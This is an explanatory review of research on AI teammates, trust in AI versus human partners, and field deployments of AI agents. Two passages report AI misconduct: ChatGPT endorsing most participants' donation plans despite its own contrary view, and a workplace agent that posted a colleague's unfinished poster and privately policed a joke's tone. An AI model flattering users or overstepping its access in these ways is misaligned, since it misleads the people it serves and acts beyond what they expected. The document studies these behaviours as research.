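Psychological safety is a group member's sense that they can take risks and admit mistakes without the others holding it against them. Participants rated their own psychological safety, and trained raters who didn't know which groups had an AI judged the quality of the discussion.

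Groups with a supportive AI and groups with a contrarian AI had the same number of humans, so the number of humans can't explain the differences between them. They differed by 0.82 standard deviations in safety and 1.45 in discussion quality, more than either kind of group differed from the all-human groups. Groups with a supportive AI also had better discussions than groups of three humans, but the raters read the whole chat, so the AI's own messages may have raised the score.

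A pleasant discussion didn't necessarily help people think. In the survival task, people who had worked with one other human and a contrarian AI improved their rankings more than people from all-human groups. There was no such benefit in the film and car tasks. Feeling less valued may therefore not have led the students with Clever Lamarr to make worse decisions.

Yan and colleagues found that the main effects of the personas remained when they took into account how well each participant had told AI from human. This shows less about belief than it seems to. Their index is essentially:

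detection = share of AI members identified + share of humans identified − 1

A participant with one AI and one human teammate would score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if they took both for AI, and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 if they took both for human. The index measures only accuracy, so it does not distinguish between these opposite errors.

The comparison of the two personas is better evidence, because groups were randomly assigned to one or the other and people seldom recognised either as an AI. What the AI wrote could evidently change how safe people felt even when nobody told them it was an AI.

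### Words that outlast the AI

An AI's words can also affect a user's later conversation with somebody else. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on this effect. In the first, participants answered customers' complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to write empathically for some and formally for others. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with a human interviewer, and the researchers looked for traces of the AI's language in what the participant said.

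The comparison had to account for shared vocabulary, because two people who have both just dealt with complaints about late parcels will say "parcel" and "refund" whether or not an AI used those words. The researchers looked for words specific to the AI's version of the task and counted only reuse beyond what the shared task would produce. They found that participants did reuse the AI's language in the interview. All the participants had used ChatGPT, so the difference came from how it wrote rather than from whether they thought they were dealing with a machine.

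In the second experiment, teams of three or four people solved a problem with a voice assistant. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a 40-minute task with 69 people in 20 teams. The researchers varied how helpful the assistant was and how human its voice sounded. They report that it influenced the teams' shared language, what members paid attention to at the same time, their common understanding of the task and their cohesion, even when people said they didn't trust it much. Each combination of helpfulness and voice had about five teams, so the experiment provides better evidence that the assistant had an influence than of how large that influence was.

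The result for cohesion needs the most caution. Riedl and colleagues measured it partly with questions about group identity and partly by counting pronouns, since people in close groups tend to say "we" more often. But if people pick up an AI's vocabulary, they may pick up its pronouns too. The GPT-4 teammate in the survival task used "we" words more than twice as often as the students on its team did. Copying that habit would raise a person's "we" count even if she felt no closer to her colleagues.

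These experiments mostly varied what an AI said, so they provide less evidence about how believing that a member is an AI affects people. That belief may matter more for some outcomes than for others. In *Idle Minds*, Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues (2025) examined social loafing, in which people make less effort because others are there to do the work. They found that the effect of adding an AI depended on whether people perceived an AI to be present and on how confident they were in their own knowledge.

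To isolate the effect of what students believed about Clever Lamarr, researchers would have to send the same messages but vary how they describe the sender. Students who thought Clever Lamarr was human might have found him tiresome but been too polite to say so. If they had known for certain that it was software, they could have told it to post less without worrying about hurting anyone's feelings.

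## Trust in an AI partner compared with trust in a human partner

People may trust a chatbot less than a colleague because they are prejudiced against software or because the colleague is right more often. A fair comparison therefore needs a human and an AI that perform equally well on the same task. The results also depend on what participants are told about their partner. If researchers attribute identical work to a human for some participants and to an AI for others, any difference in trust comes from what participants believe about the partner. If researchers hide which partner is the AI, any difference comes from how each partner behaves. In some studies, participants talk to a real chatbot or a real person and are told which it is. This design is closest to office life, but it can't separate the effects of belief and behaviour.

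The result also depends on which human the AI is compared with. Someone may trust ChatGPT more than a stranger but less than her doctor, so a finding that people trust AI more than humans means little unless the reader knows who the humans were.

Participants also don't always believe that a human partner is human, even when researchers tell them so. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and promised them that the study involved no deception. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those advised by a human believed their adviser was human. In the groups that Yan and colleagues studied, where nobody announced the AI members, participants recognised only 56% of the humans as human. Such doubts can make the effect of a partner's identity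 look smaller than it is, because some people in the "human" condition think their partner is an AI.

### How people can trust an AI less and follow it more

Trust questionnaires often combine statements about a partner's competence with statements about its goodwill, but a decision may depend on competence alone. Suppose the railway's marketing employee estimates how many passengers each of ten evening trains will carry. For each train, she then sees a second estimate and can switch to it or keep her own. The second estimates come from a colleague one week and from an equally accurate AI the next.

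| | Colleague | AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Is good at this" (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| "Cares about my interests" (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Trust score (average of the two) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Estimates she switched to | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A user reports less trust in an AI partner than in a human colleague because she doubts that the AI cares about her. She still follows the AI's passenger counts more often than the colleague's, because counting doesn't require caring and she thinks the AI is slightly better at it. If she needed to admit that she had lost last month's figures, she would probably go to the colleague.

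People can also rely on a partner for reasons other than trust. A worker may accept a colleague's estimate to avoid offending him, or an AI's because she wants to finish work for the day. Following either more often isn't necessarily wise, because her own estimates may be better than both of theirs.

### Competence and goodwill

The AI in the invented example has the same profile as the one tested in *AI Agents as Team Members* (Dennis, Lakhiwal and Sachdeva, 2023). The experiment varied whether a team member was a human or an AI, whether that member performed well, and how well the other members performed. Participants rated the AI higher than the human on ability and integrity but lower on benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the team. These differences offset each other, so the experiment found no difference in overall trustworthiness or in willingness to work with the AI. High ability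 with less goodwill suits a service provider better than a teammate, and participants were less satisfied with how the team worked when it included an AI.

Dennis and colleagues found no sign that participants judged a poorly performing AI more harshly than a poorly performing human. When both performed well, participants perceived less conflict with the AI than with the human.

In *My colleague is an AI!*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) measured cognitive and affective trust separately. Their 127 participants, mostly students, imagined being the marketing expert in a team that was planning an author's book tour. The team's data analyst left, and participants read the replacement's online portfolio. The portfolios were identical except that some called the newcomer a "data analyst" and others a "data analyst AI agent". This held the newcomer's described performance constant, but no AI took part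 in the study.

In a second set of experiments, described in *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), Georganta and Ulfert had students design a fitness app together by text chat. Each member held information that the others needed. In some teams, one student posed as an AI, and the others believed they were working with one. Georganta and Ulfert chose this method, called a Wizard of Oz design, because the AI available at the time could not hold a natural conversation. The table shows average trust in the AI, then in the human in the same role, on a scale from 1 to 5.

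| Situation | Cognitive trust | Affective trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a newcomer's portfolio (127 people) | 4.24 / 4.28 | 3.58 / 4.02 |
| Chatting in pairs (247 pairs) | 3.95 / 4.25 | 3.40 / 3.51 |
| Chatting in threes (106 teams) | 3.93 / 3.95 | 3.21 / 3.44 |

Only two of these differences are statistically reliable. Readers of the portfolio had less affective trust in the AI, and students in pairs had less cognitive trust in it. In groups of three, neither kind of trust differed reliably.

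Differences between the set-ups could explain the reversal. The portfolio attested to the analyst's skills, so readers had little reason to doubt them, whereas the students had to judge their partner's skill from messages. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that the students expected more of an AI and were disappointed. The researchers had also told all the students to stick to the facts and avoid emotions. A human partner who obeyed had little chance to seem caring, which would narrow the gap in affective trust.

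Chance may also explain much of the reversal. The human scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.44 points. The gap in cognitive trust fell from 0.30 in pairs to 0.02 in groups of three, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The results are compatible with a modest preference for the human on both kinds of trust, which each experiment detected only in part.

The designers' belief that their partner was an AI may not fully explain their lower trust either. The students who played the AI knew their partners were human, yet they too reported less trust than students in the same role in all-human pairs, by 0.25 points for cognitive trust and 0.30 for affective trust. Prejudice against AI can't explain this, because they weren't rating an AI. Perhaps their partners wrote to them more curtly, or perhaps it is hard to feel close to someone while pretending to be a machine. In either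 case the conversations probably differed, so the designers' lower trust in the "AI" may partly reflect a worse conversation.

### Whether people act on the advice

Georganta and Ulfert's first study also looked for differences in behaviour and found none, but its measure was only distantly related to reliance. Participants chose, for instance, whether a supervisor should distribute the tasks or the team should decide together, and the researchers counted the team decision as the most trusting choice. Someone could choose that and still intend to ignore everything the analyst wrote. The choices were also almost unrelated to participants' trust ratings, with correlations of −0.07 for cognitive trust and −0.10 for affective trust.

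*Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring reliance. In two studies, people solved chess puzzles or designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and misled others into thinking it was human. People accepted the partner's decisions more often when they believed it was an AI. The partner's performance affected how well the two did together, but its supposed identity did not. The researchers therefore advise against passing an AI off as a human.

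People accepted more of the AI's decisions but did no better or worse overall. This may be because accepting more advice helps when the partner is good and hurts when it is bad, so the two effects could cancel out across the experiment.

Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes an older experiment that reached a different conclusion about disguise. Two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and bots obtained more cooperation when they passed as human. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the tasks call for different kinds of trust. To accept a chess move, a player only has to believe that the partner plays well, whereas cooperating requires believing that the partner will return the favour, which is closer to trusting the partner's goodwill.

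The AI label doesn't always reduce cooperation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a group game, and their trust and perceived fairness were about the same whether a teammate was labelled human or AI. Players with the AI felt slightly less pressure to match what the others were contributing. They considered it trustworthy and part of the team, but saw its role as more that of a tool than a teammate. Players saw only anonymous information about the group as a whole, so they had little chance to single out the AI for suspicion.

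### A chatbot and a stranger on giving money away

In the most recent direct comparison, by Maier and colleagues, participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the human advisers.

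Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, with a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. Someone picked at random from the ChatGPT group would give their adviser the higher rating about 74% of the time. ChatGPT also seemed more rational and more convincing. But the donations hardly differed:

| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
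| None | £30.40 |

The true difference between the two kinds of adviser could plausibly be anywhere from £8 less with ChatGPT to £3 more. The gap between trust and behaviour here differs from the one in the invented example because people reported more trust in the AI but acted much as they did with a human.

This doesn't show that they ignored the advice. Among advisers who suggested an amount, ChatGPT's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so people who followed either would have given about the same. ChatGPT also endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. If an adviser endorses a plan and the person carries it out, the donation is the same whether or not they relied on the adviser. Measuring reliance would require advisers to recommend something that people weren't already inclined to do.

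ChatGPT's agreeableness probably also helped its ratings. The more participants thought an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it, whether or not the adviser was human (a correlation of about −0.4 in both groups). Yet ChatGPT was adapting to them heavily. When Maier and colleagues simply asked the model how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

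The human advisers also wrote only 65 words per conversation on average, compared with 525 for ChatGPT, and gave reasons for their recommendations much less often. A fairer test of prejudice would have them send ChatGPT's messages under their own names. Still, ChatGPT's longer and more fully explained advice is a real advantage for somebody deciding whether to ask a chatbot or a stranger.

The main results stayed the same when the analysis included only people who believed they had talked to a human, so doubts about the advisers' identity don't explain them.

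### Trust that grows while the work suffers

People can also report more trust in an AI teammate without their team performing any better. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a virtual spacecraft through rings, with each member controlling part of its movement. Ten teams were all human. In twelve others, the third pilot was "Alice", an experimenter who was an expert at the task and posed as an AI. Over three sessions people came to trust Alice more, but their teams still passed through fewer rings than the all-human teams.

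People who worked with the AI pilot, Alice, moved their controls more often than people in all-human teams, although Alice moved its controls about as often as a human pilot did. Qin and colleagues think Alice's teammates were compensating for shortcomings they perceived in it. If so, they relied on Alice less than their ratings suggest.

The comparison was far from fair. Alice was an expert who had practised behaving the same way every time, while the third pilot in the human teams was a beginner who could learn alongside the others. A rigid expert may be harder to coordinate with than a flexible beginner, regardless of what she is called. The human teams also took part in an earlier phase, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of team.

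### Affective trust without the label

If people have less affective trust in an AI because they know it is an AI, hiding its identity should remove the deficit. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 participants exchanged text messages for seven days with two partners, a human and a language model posing as one. Both partners followed the same instructions for winning a person's confidence. The model received markedly higher trust scores than the human. Twenty of the 22 participants correctly identified the AI, but only after being told that one of their partners had been one.

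Together with the portfolio experiment, this result suggests that the AI label lowers affective trust, while a model's messages can raise it. The evidence is weak, because 22 people is a small group and a more charming human might have earned more trust than the model. A proper test would need messages from both a human and a model, each labelled as human for some people and as AI for others.

Some people confide in an AI while knowing that it is a machine. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) draws on diaries, chats and interviews from 24 people who regularly used generative AI for emotional support. All of them mentioned convenience, and most worried less about privacy or social consequences than when they relied on other people. Telling a chatbot about a quarrel may therefore require less affective trust than telling a friend, because the chatbot won't bring it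 up in front of others, though the study had no human partners for comparison. The study also found that the AI's warm, personalised language seemed to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine.

### Why the average across studies misleads

Well before chatbots, researchers disagreed about how much people trust advice from machines. A 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's in a range of estimation and forecasting tasks. These programs produced numbers rather than held conversations, so neither result can be assumed to apply to current chatbots.

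*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, published in Psychological Bulletin in 2025, tried to reconcile such findings. Jackson Lu of MIT and his colleagues combined 163 earlier studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. They propose that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't need to take their personal circumstances into account. Otherwise, they prefer the human, by an average of half a standard deviation.

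A single average over all the studies would hide differences between tasks. Suppose people prefer AI by 0.3 standard deviations for forecasting and prefer humans by 0.5 for medical advice. If two-thirds of the studies concern medicine, the average is 0.23 in favour of humans, and people seem averse to AI. If two-thirds concern forecasting, the average is 0.03 in favour of AI, and people seem to have no preference. The two averages differ only because the mix of topics studied is different.

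Averages can also mix different kinds of response. A second meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people generally prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but rate human and AI advice about equally when they only judge the content as bystanders. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Lu and his colleagues similarly found that AI did better in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour.

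Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, that people accepted more decisions from the partner they thought was an AI. "Behaviour" may be too broad a category here, because it includes both choosing whom to consult, such as a human doctor over a medical chatbot, and accepting a single answer from an existing partner, such as a chess move. The donation study is also hard to fit into the pattern, because participants rated the AI's advice higher even though the decision was personal. Current chatbots can respond to somebody's circumstances, which may remove one reason for preferring a human. The older studies in an average can't reflect that.

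### What makes people accept an AI newcomer

Sorting the evidence by kind of trust suggests that an AI often starts with a deficit in goodwill. How much that matters depends on what people want from it. In Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, the question was what makes a team receptive to a new AI member. They looked at two impressions, warmth (whether the AI seems well-intentioned) and competence (whether it seems able), and split receptivity into three parts:

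- Reflection, or changing the team's routines to fit the newcomer.
- Knowledge utilisation, or using what the newcomer knows.
- Psychological acceptance, or regarding it as a valuable member.

In one study, participants watched a video and imagined adding one of eight AI teammates to a team. In another, laboratory teams worked with a "Wizard of Oz" teammate, a supposed AI controlled by a person. Perceived warmth and competence both affected how receptive people were to the AI, but competence was particularly important for using its knowledge and accepting it. Team members who accepted the AI more also thought the team had better long-term prospects.

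Harris-Watson told Hoffa that likability usually matters most with human colleagues. This could explain why participants in the experiment by Dennis and colleagues saw less benevolence in an AI but were just as willing to work with it. However, calling a teammate a "valuable member" is partly a judgement of usefulness, which gives competence an advantage in predicting acceptance. Harris-Watson and colleagues also based their contrast with human teammates on earlier research, which used different tasks and measures. A direct test would introduce a warm and a competent newcomer to similar teams, describing each as human to some teams and as AI to others.

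### Whether human likeness helps

There is mixed evidence that people trust an AI more when it is given a face, a name or a friendly voice to make it seem warmer, partly because researchers don't agree on what trust is. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from January 2023 to June 2025 on how design affects trust in AI. Twelve gave no definition of trust, and the other 21 took theirs from nine different sources. Twenty-four measured trust only by what people reported, and two only by how people behaved. In most of these studies, a design could therefore appear successful because it made people like the AI more, even if they didn't use it any better.

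In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants in several countries answered questions and played a game that measured their trust in an AI. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Someone who sent 40 points and got back 60 of the resulting 120 would finish with 120. More human-like design made people anthropomorphise the AI more, but its effects on trust and engagement varied. The game measures an unusual kind of trust, because the researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points.

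Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) propose the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM) in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. The model treats trust as a person's confidence that they can predict when a system will fail. A face gives no information about failures, so the model predicts that any trust it produces will fade as people see how the system performs. A human-like feature should improve trust calibration only if it warns people about likely errors.

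They tested this with 98 students who identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. For each of 96 images, a system called SAM announced the type of ship and its heading, and the student could accept or correct the answer. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, so exactly half of its answers were correct. Some students saw a humanoid robot and others a camera lens. The voice also came in three versions, with identical words:

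| SAM's voice | What the tone meant |
|---|---|
| Monotone | Nothing |
| Random rise and fall | Nothing, though it sounded more human |
| Meaningful rise and fall | A falling tone for a correct part of the answer, a questioning tone for a wrong one |

Students found the robot more human-like than the lens, but there was no evidence that SAM's appearance affected how much they trusted it, how accurately they used its answers or how confident they were in accepting them. The meaningful voice improved all three compared with the other two voices. The random voice sounded as human as the meaningful one, so human-like sound alone can't explain the benefit.

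The experiment gave the meaningful voice an advantage that real systems lack. SAM's tone rose exactly where it was wrong, so a student who understood the signal could have found every error. A chatbot often can't detect its own errors, and a doubtful tone in the wrong places would mislead people. HATEM also doesn't require a voice. An office chatbot with no personality could convey the same doubt by displaying a question mark beside an answer.

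### Following random advice

Nothing so far shows whether people's trust is deserved, which depends on how good the advice is. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested trust in worthless advice. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they briefly saw eight aerial pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A human-like robot gave its opinion, disagreeing with them at random half the time. Participants could then change their answer, and they decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether any answer was right.

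In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants' initial answers were correct 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to fire in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell to 53.8%. It would have fallen further, to about 46%, if they had been equally likely to change right and wrong answers, but they were more willing to change wrong ones.

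Changing an answer wasn't unreasonable given what they knew. When two independent judges disagree about a question with only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If *p* is how often the participant is right and *q* is how often the robot is, the chance that the participant is right in a disagreement is:

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

If a participant is right 72% of the time and the robot guesses (*q* = 0.5), the participant's first answer still has a 72% chance of being right when the two disagree, so the participant should never switch. If the robot were right 80% of the time, that chance would be only 39%, and switching would be sensible. The participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was better than they were. The robot had told them that it was built to process images but could make mistakes, and people who thought it more intelligent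 followed it more. Those who switched had also been less sure of their first answer than those who kept theirs.

People followed the robot as much when it appeared on a screen as when it stood in the room. In a second experiment, which compared virtual robots of varying human likeness, people trusted the most human-like robot modestly more than the least human-like one. This fits HATEM well enough, because the participants never saw the robots make errors and so couldn't correct their first impression from experience.

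The experiments had no human adviser, so they don't show that people follow bad advice from an AI more than bad advice from a human. A confident human teammate giving random opinions might have been just as persuasive. The task was a deliberately simplified simulation, not a model of how armed forces identify targets.

Showing people how an AI reached its answer can make their trust in it less well calibrated, as Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) found in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. In their experiment with 752 people, seeing the AI's reasoning, whether brief or extensive, increased trust in its recommendations and agreement with them. Participants also used less of the relevant information that they had and the AI did not. The railway employee, for example, may know that a football match will fill Thursday's late train. If the chatbot predicts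 an empty train and presents a tidy argument from past ticket sales, she may accept the forecast and forget about the match. By contrast, Georganta and Ulfert suggest in the paper on their chat experiments that explanations can help people recognise when an AI's reasoning is right or wrong.

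## AI partners in real workplaces

Most people in the trust experiments worked briefly with a stranger or an unfamiliar AI, and their jobs didn't depend on the result. Employees meet the same colleagues again the next day and may have to defend their work to a manager. Field experiments assign people at random, as laboratory studies do, but either have them do real work or test what they make on the public.

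### A day of product development

For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) had 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spend a working day developing new products. Participants worked on real, long-standing problems from their own business units, and the best proposals would go to the unit's leaders. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions:

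- alone without AI
- alone with generative AI
- in a pair without AI
- in a pair with generative AI

Every pair combined somebody from research and development with somebody from the commercial side.

Independent evaluators rated proposals from people who worked alone with AI about as highly as those from pairs without it. AI also made up for some missing expertise. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it, both groups produced more balanced proposals. People who used AI reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than people who worked alone without it.

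Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can reproduce some of the benefits of teamwork, and they call it a "cybernetic teammate". Their experiment is good evidence that AI can replace part of what a second person adds to a proposal, but much weaker evidence that AI acts as a teammate. The researchers varied whether people had AI, not what role it had, and their three main outcomes were quality, expertise and emotions. Equal quality is compatible with AI being a tool, a service provider or a teammate. A food processor lets one cook chop as many vegetables as two, but it is still a tool, and an outside consultancy that supplied a chemist with the commercial knowledge she lacks would still be a service provider.

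The researchers' analysis of each stage of the work suggests that AI acted more like a service provider. It mainly improved the ideas people came up with and did little to help them pick the best one. The chatbot in the railway example became a teammate when it questioned the brief and argued against a favourite line, which is closer to choosing ideas than to supplying them. Current systems may be better critics, however. Dell'Acqua and colleagues released a first version of the paper in 2025, so their participants used AI well behind the systems of late 2026.

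The emotional benefit is also hard to interpret, because the researchers compared people using AI with people working alone without it. Getting help with a difficult problem is a relief whether it comes from a friend or a search engine. To show that AI is good company, the researchers would have to compare people's feelings about it with their feelings about a human partner.

A single day also leaves out much of what a colleague contributes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare their pairs to "flash teams", which come together for one project. A longstanding colleague may remember why the team rejected a similar idea two years ago, and can present the proposal if its author falls ill. Four of the paper's eleven authors work at Procter & Gamble, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose flattering results.

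### Making advertisements with an undisclosed partner

The Procter & Gamble experiment compared what people produced. For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) also recorded each message and edit as people worked with their partners. The paper's 19 October 2026 version revises some earlier figures.

Researchers recruited 2,234 Americans online in October 2024 and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person shared an online workspace with another participant or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. The software prompted it every ten seconds to decide whether to act. Participants learned only after the task whether their partner had been a person or an AI.

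| Outcome | AI partner compared with human partner |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 9 percentage points higher |
| Share of social and emotional messages | 11 percentage points lower |
| Rated quality of the text (1 to 7) | 0.32 points higher |
| Rated quality of the images (1 to 7) | 0.14 points lower |

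The first figure is output per person, and a human pair has two people. The totals imply that a human pair made about 7.7 advertisements and a person with an AI about 5.8. Replacing the second human with AI therefore reduced the team's output by about a quarter but halved the human labour.

People gave the AI more instructions and suggestions, while human pairs did more to build rapport, for instance by apologising for a coffee break. People sent the AI 56% more messages overall, and the share that were social was 11 percentage points lower. At those rates, someone who sends a human partner 20 messages, ten of them social, would send an AI about 31, 12 of them social. People may therefore have been just as chatty with the AI but given it many more instructions.

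Giving instructions suggests that people treated the AI as a service provider. One participant, for example, asked it for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk. But in another of Ju and Aral's examples from the teams with AI, one partner proposes dividing the work so that one writes the headline and the other handles the image, as teammates would. The researchers counted both as task messages because their categories separate work from small talk but don't separate giving orders from cooperating.

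Ju and Aral also report that people delegated 17% more work to an AI than to a human, based on the AI writing 58% of the text and a human partner writing 50%. The average for human partners had to be 50%, because if one person in a pair writes 80% of the text, the other writes 20%. That figure therefore doesn't measure how willing people were to hand work to another human. The AI may also have written so much because the software repeatedly prompted it to decide whether to act.

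Ju and Aral found that 94.5% of participants who had worked with an AI partner identified it as an AI afterwards, while only 57.4% of those with a human partner identified that partner as human. They counted anyone who answered at or above the midpoint of the scale as believing the partner was an AI, so unsure participants raised the first figure and lowered the second. Participants who recognised the AI sent it a higher share of task messages than those who did not. This fits the idea that people drop some of their social habits when they know a partner is software, but the group that failed to recognise the AI was very small.

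In teams with AI, people who wrote more about the task made better advertisements, while human pairs who chatted more produced a larger number of them. The researchers randomly assigned only the partner, not the style of conversation, so these results don't show that people would do better by skipping pleasantries with a chatbot and keeping them for colleagues. Someone with a clear picture of a good advertisement will probably give more precise instructions and also produce a better result, whether or not they are polite to the AI.

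In the field part of the experiment, the researchers showed about 2,000 of the advertisements to users of the social network X, nearly five million times in all. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ reliably in how often people clicked on them, what each click cost or how long people read the report afterwards. The experiment compared AI partners with human ones, but it does not show what either adds because nobody worked alone. The Procter & Gamble experiment is better for that question.

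### An agent in the team chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes an agent that joined more than 20 existing teams at a large technology company over five months, whereas the AI in both experiments was present for no more than a day. The agent, called Team Agent, had its own account, like an employee, and could read and write in the team's chats, documents and lists of software bugs. It scheduled meetings, filed bugs, summarised discussions and gave people feedback on how they communicated. Staff could ask it for help, but it also acted without being asked. Its developers gave it a friendly persona so that people would treat it as a teammate and not just as a tool.

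In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. They deliberately included people who liked the agent and people who didn't. Eleven were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. All the authors work at Google, and some of them built the agent. The interviewers did not help build it, and the developers saw only anonymised quotations.

Several breakdowns occurred because the agent could identify which actions were available to it but not which ones colleagues would expect. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 bugs, although fixing them was not an executive's job. A member of another team had stored an unfinished poster in a shared folder. She told a colleague who asked about it that it was looking good and she couldn't wait to show everyone, and the agent then posted the link. She had given the team access to the folder, but a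 human colleague would probably have understood that she wanted to choose when to show the poster.

The agent also had trouble telling an old draft from a current document. One morning, a team's developers found a batch of comments telling them to correct contradictions that were only differences between versions, and they lost time sorting this out. A mistake by an agent with a teammate's access can waste the whole team's time, rather than just one user's, as is usual with a tool.

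People disagreed most about the limits of their relationship with the agent. An engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking. It sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback in private, "as a team member". The lead was impressed and shared the message, and a colleague concluded from this one message, "It has a feeling." In a different team, the agent privately objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke, and a teammate was alarmed that it was policing people's language. Another participant felt they had to be "super positive all the time" so that it wouldn't complain.

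The teammate persona divided people in the same way. One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". A participant elsewhere said that a teammate is human and the agent is not. Another, who evidently would have preferred a service provider, objected to the agent's cheerfulness, saying that a personal assistant wouldn't send the boss encouraging emojis.

People also disagreed about who was in charge of the AI. One compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. Others called it a "failing apprentice" or a "talkative intern". Some refused to take personal feedback from it because they considered that a manager's job. But one manager thought it might usefully point out bad behaviour in a chat when nobody else dared to. An AI could be well placed to do that because it has no career to protect, provided the manager wants to hear about the behaviour.

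Several participants wanted the agent to start with easy tasks and earn more trust and freedom, as a new employee does. One team did this by limiting it to low-risk work in an internal chat. The approach assumes that someone who handles small tasks well will probably handle larger ones well. But participants found that the agent could be excellent at finding faults in software and hopeless at social norms, a combination they rarely saw in people. One user asked it to respond less often. It agreed, but she couldn't tell whether or where it had stored the instruction.

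The agent's presence also changed what people expected of each other. One engineer described a "bystander effect" in a chat where people asked for help. The agent would respond without solving the problem, and colleagues then stayed silent because they assumed somebody was handling it. Others moved discussions about hiring into chats the agent couldn't read. But when a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, it found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier and everybody had missed, and the lead approved it.

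These accounts show problems with an AI teammate that a short experiment with strangers would miss, because strangers don't share a vice-president who might get annoyed or a private chat they can move to. The accounts can't show how often these problems occur. One participant suspected that the team was using its chat less since the agent arrived, but the researchers didn't measure this. The staff of a technology company may also be more patient with experimental software than most workers. If so, the same agent would cause more trouble at the railway.

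### What people say about AI and how they treat it

A participant who insists that only humans are teammates may still thank the agent, argue with it or feel hurt by its criticism. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) studied this inconsistency in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*. They define relational dissonance as a mismatch between a person's stated view of the AI and the relationship that develops in the conversation.

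Gulay and colleagues held three workshops between March and May 2025 with 22 qualitative researchers, who analyse material such as interviews. This group is revealing because their profession expects them to do the interpreting themselves, which gives them good reason to call AI a tool. The participants filled in a questionnaire about AI before the workshop, then used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise invented interview transcripts and write two research questions. Afterwards they read each other's chats, chose pictures to represent AI and discussed their experience together. Gulay and colleagues compared what participants had said with what they had typed.

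Participants approached the systems as tools but often interacted with them in ways that resembled dealing with a person, mostly without noticing. A hypothetical researcher might write in the questionnaire that AI is a text-processing tool, and an hour later type, "Sorry, I explained that badly. What do you think she meant?" She would be apologising to the chatbot as if she had wasted its time, and inviting it to share in the interpretation.

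Gulay and colleagues don't regard relational dissonance as a mistake or hypocrisy. They distinguish it from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, because people with relational dissonance may feel none. An apology like this one could come from the mindless social habits that Nass described, and would then reveal little about the role the researcher gives the AI. The question about the interview reveals more, because her summary may depend on the answer.

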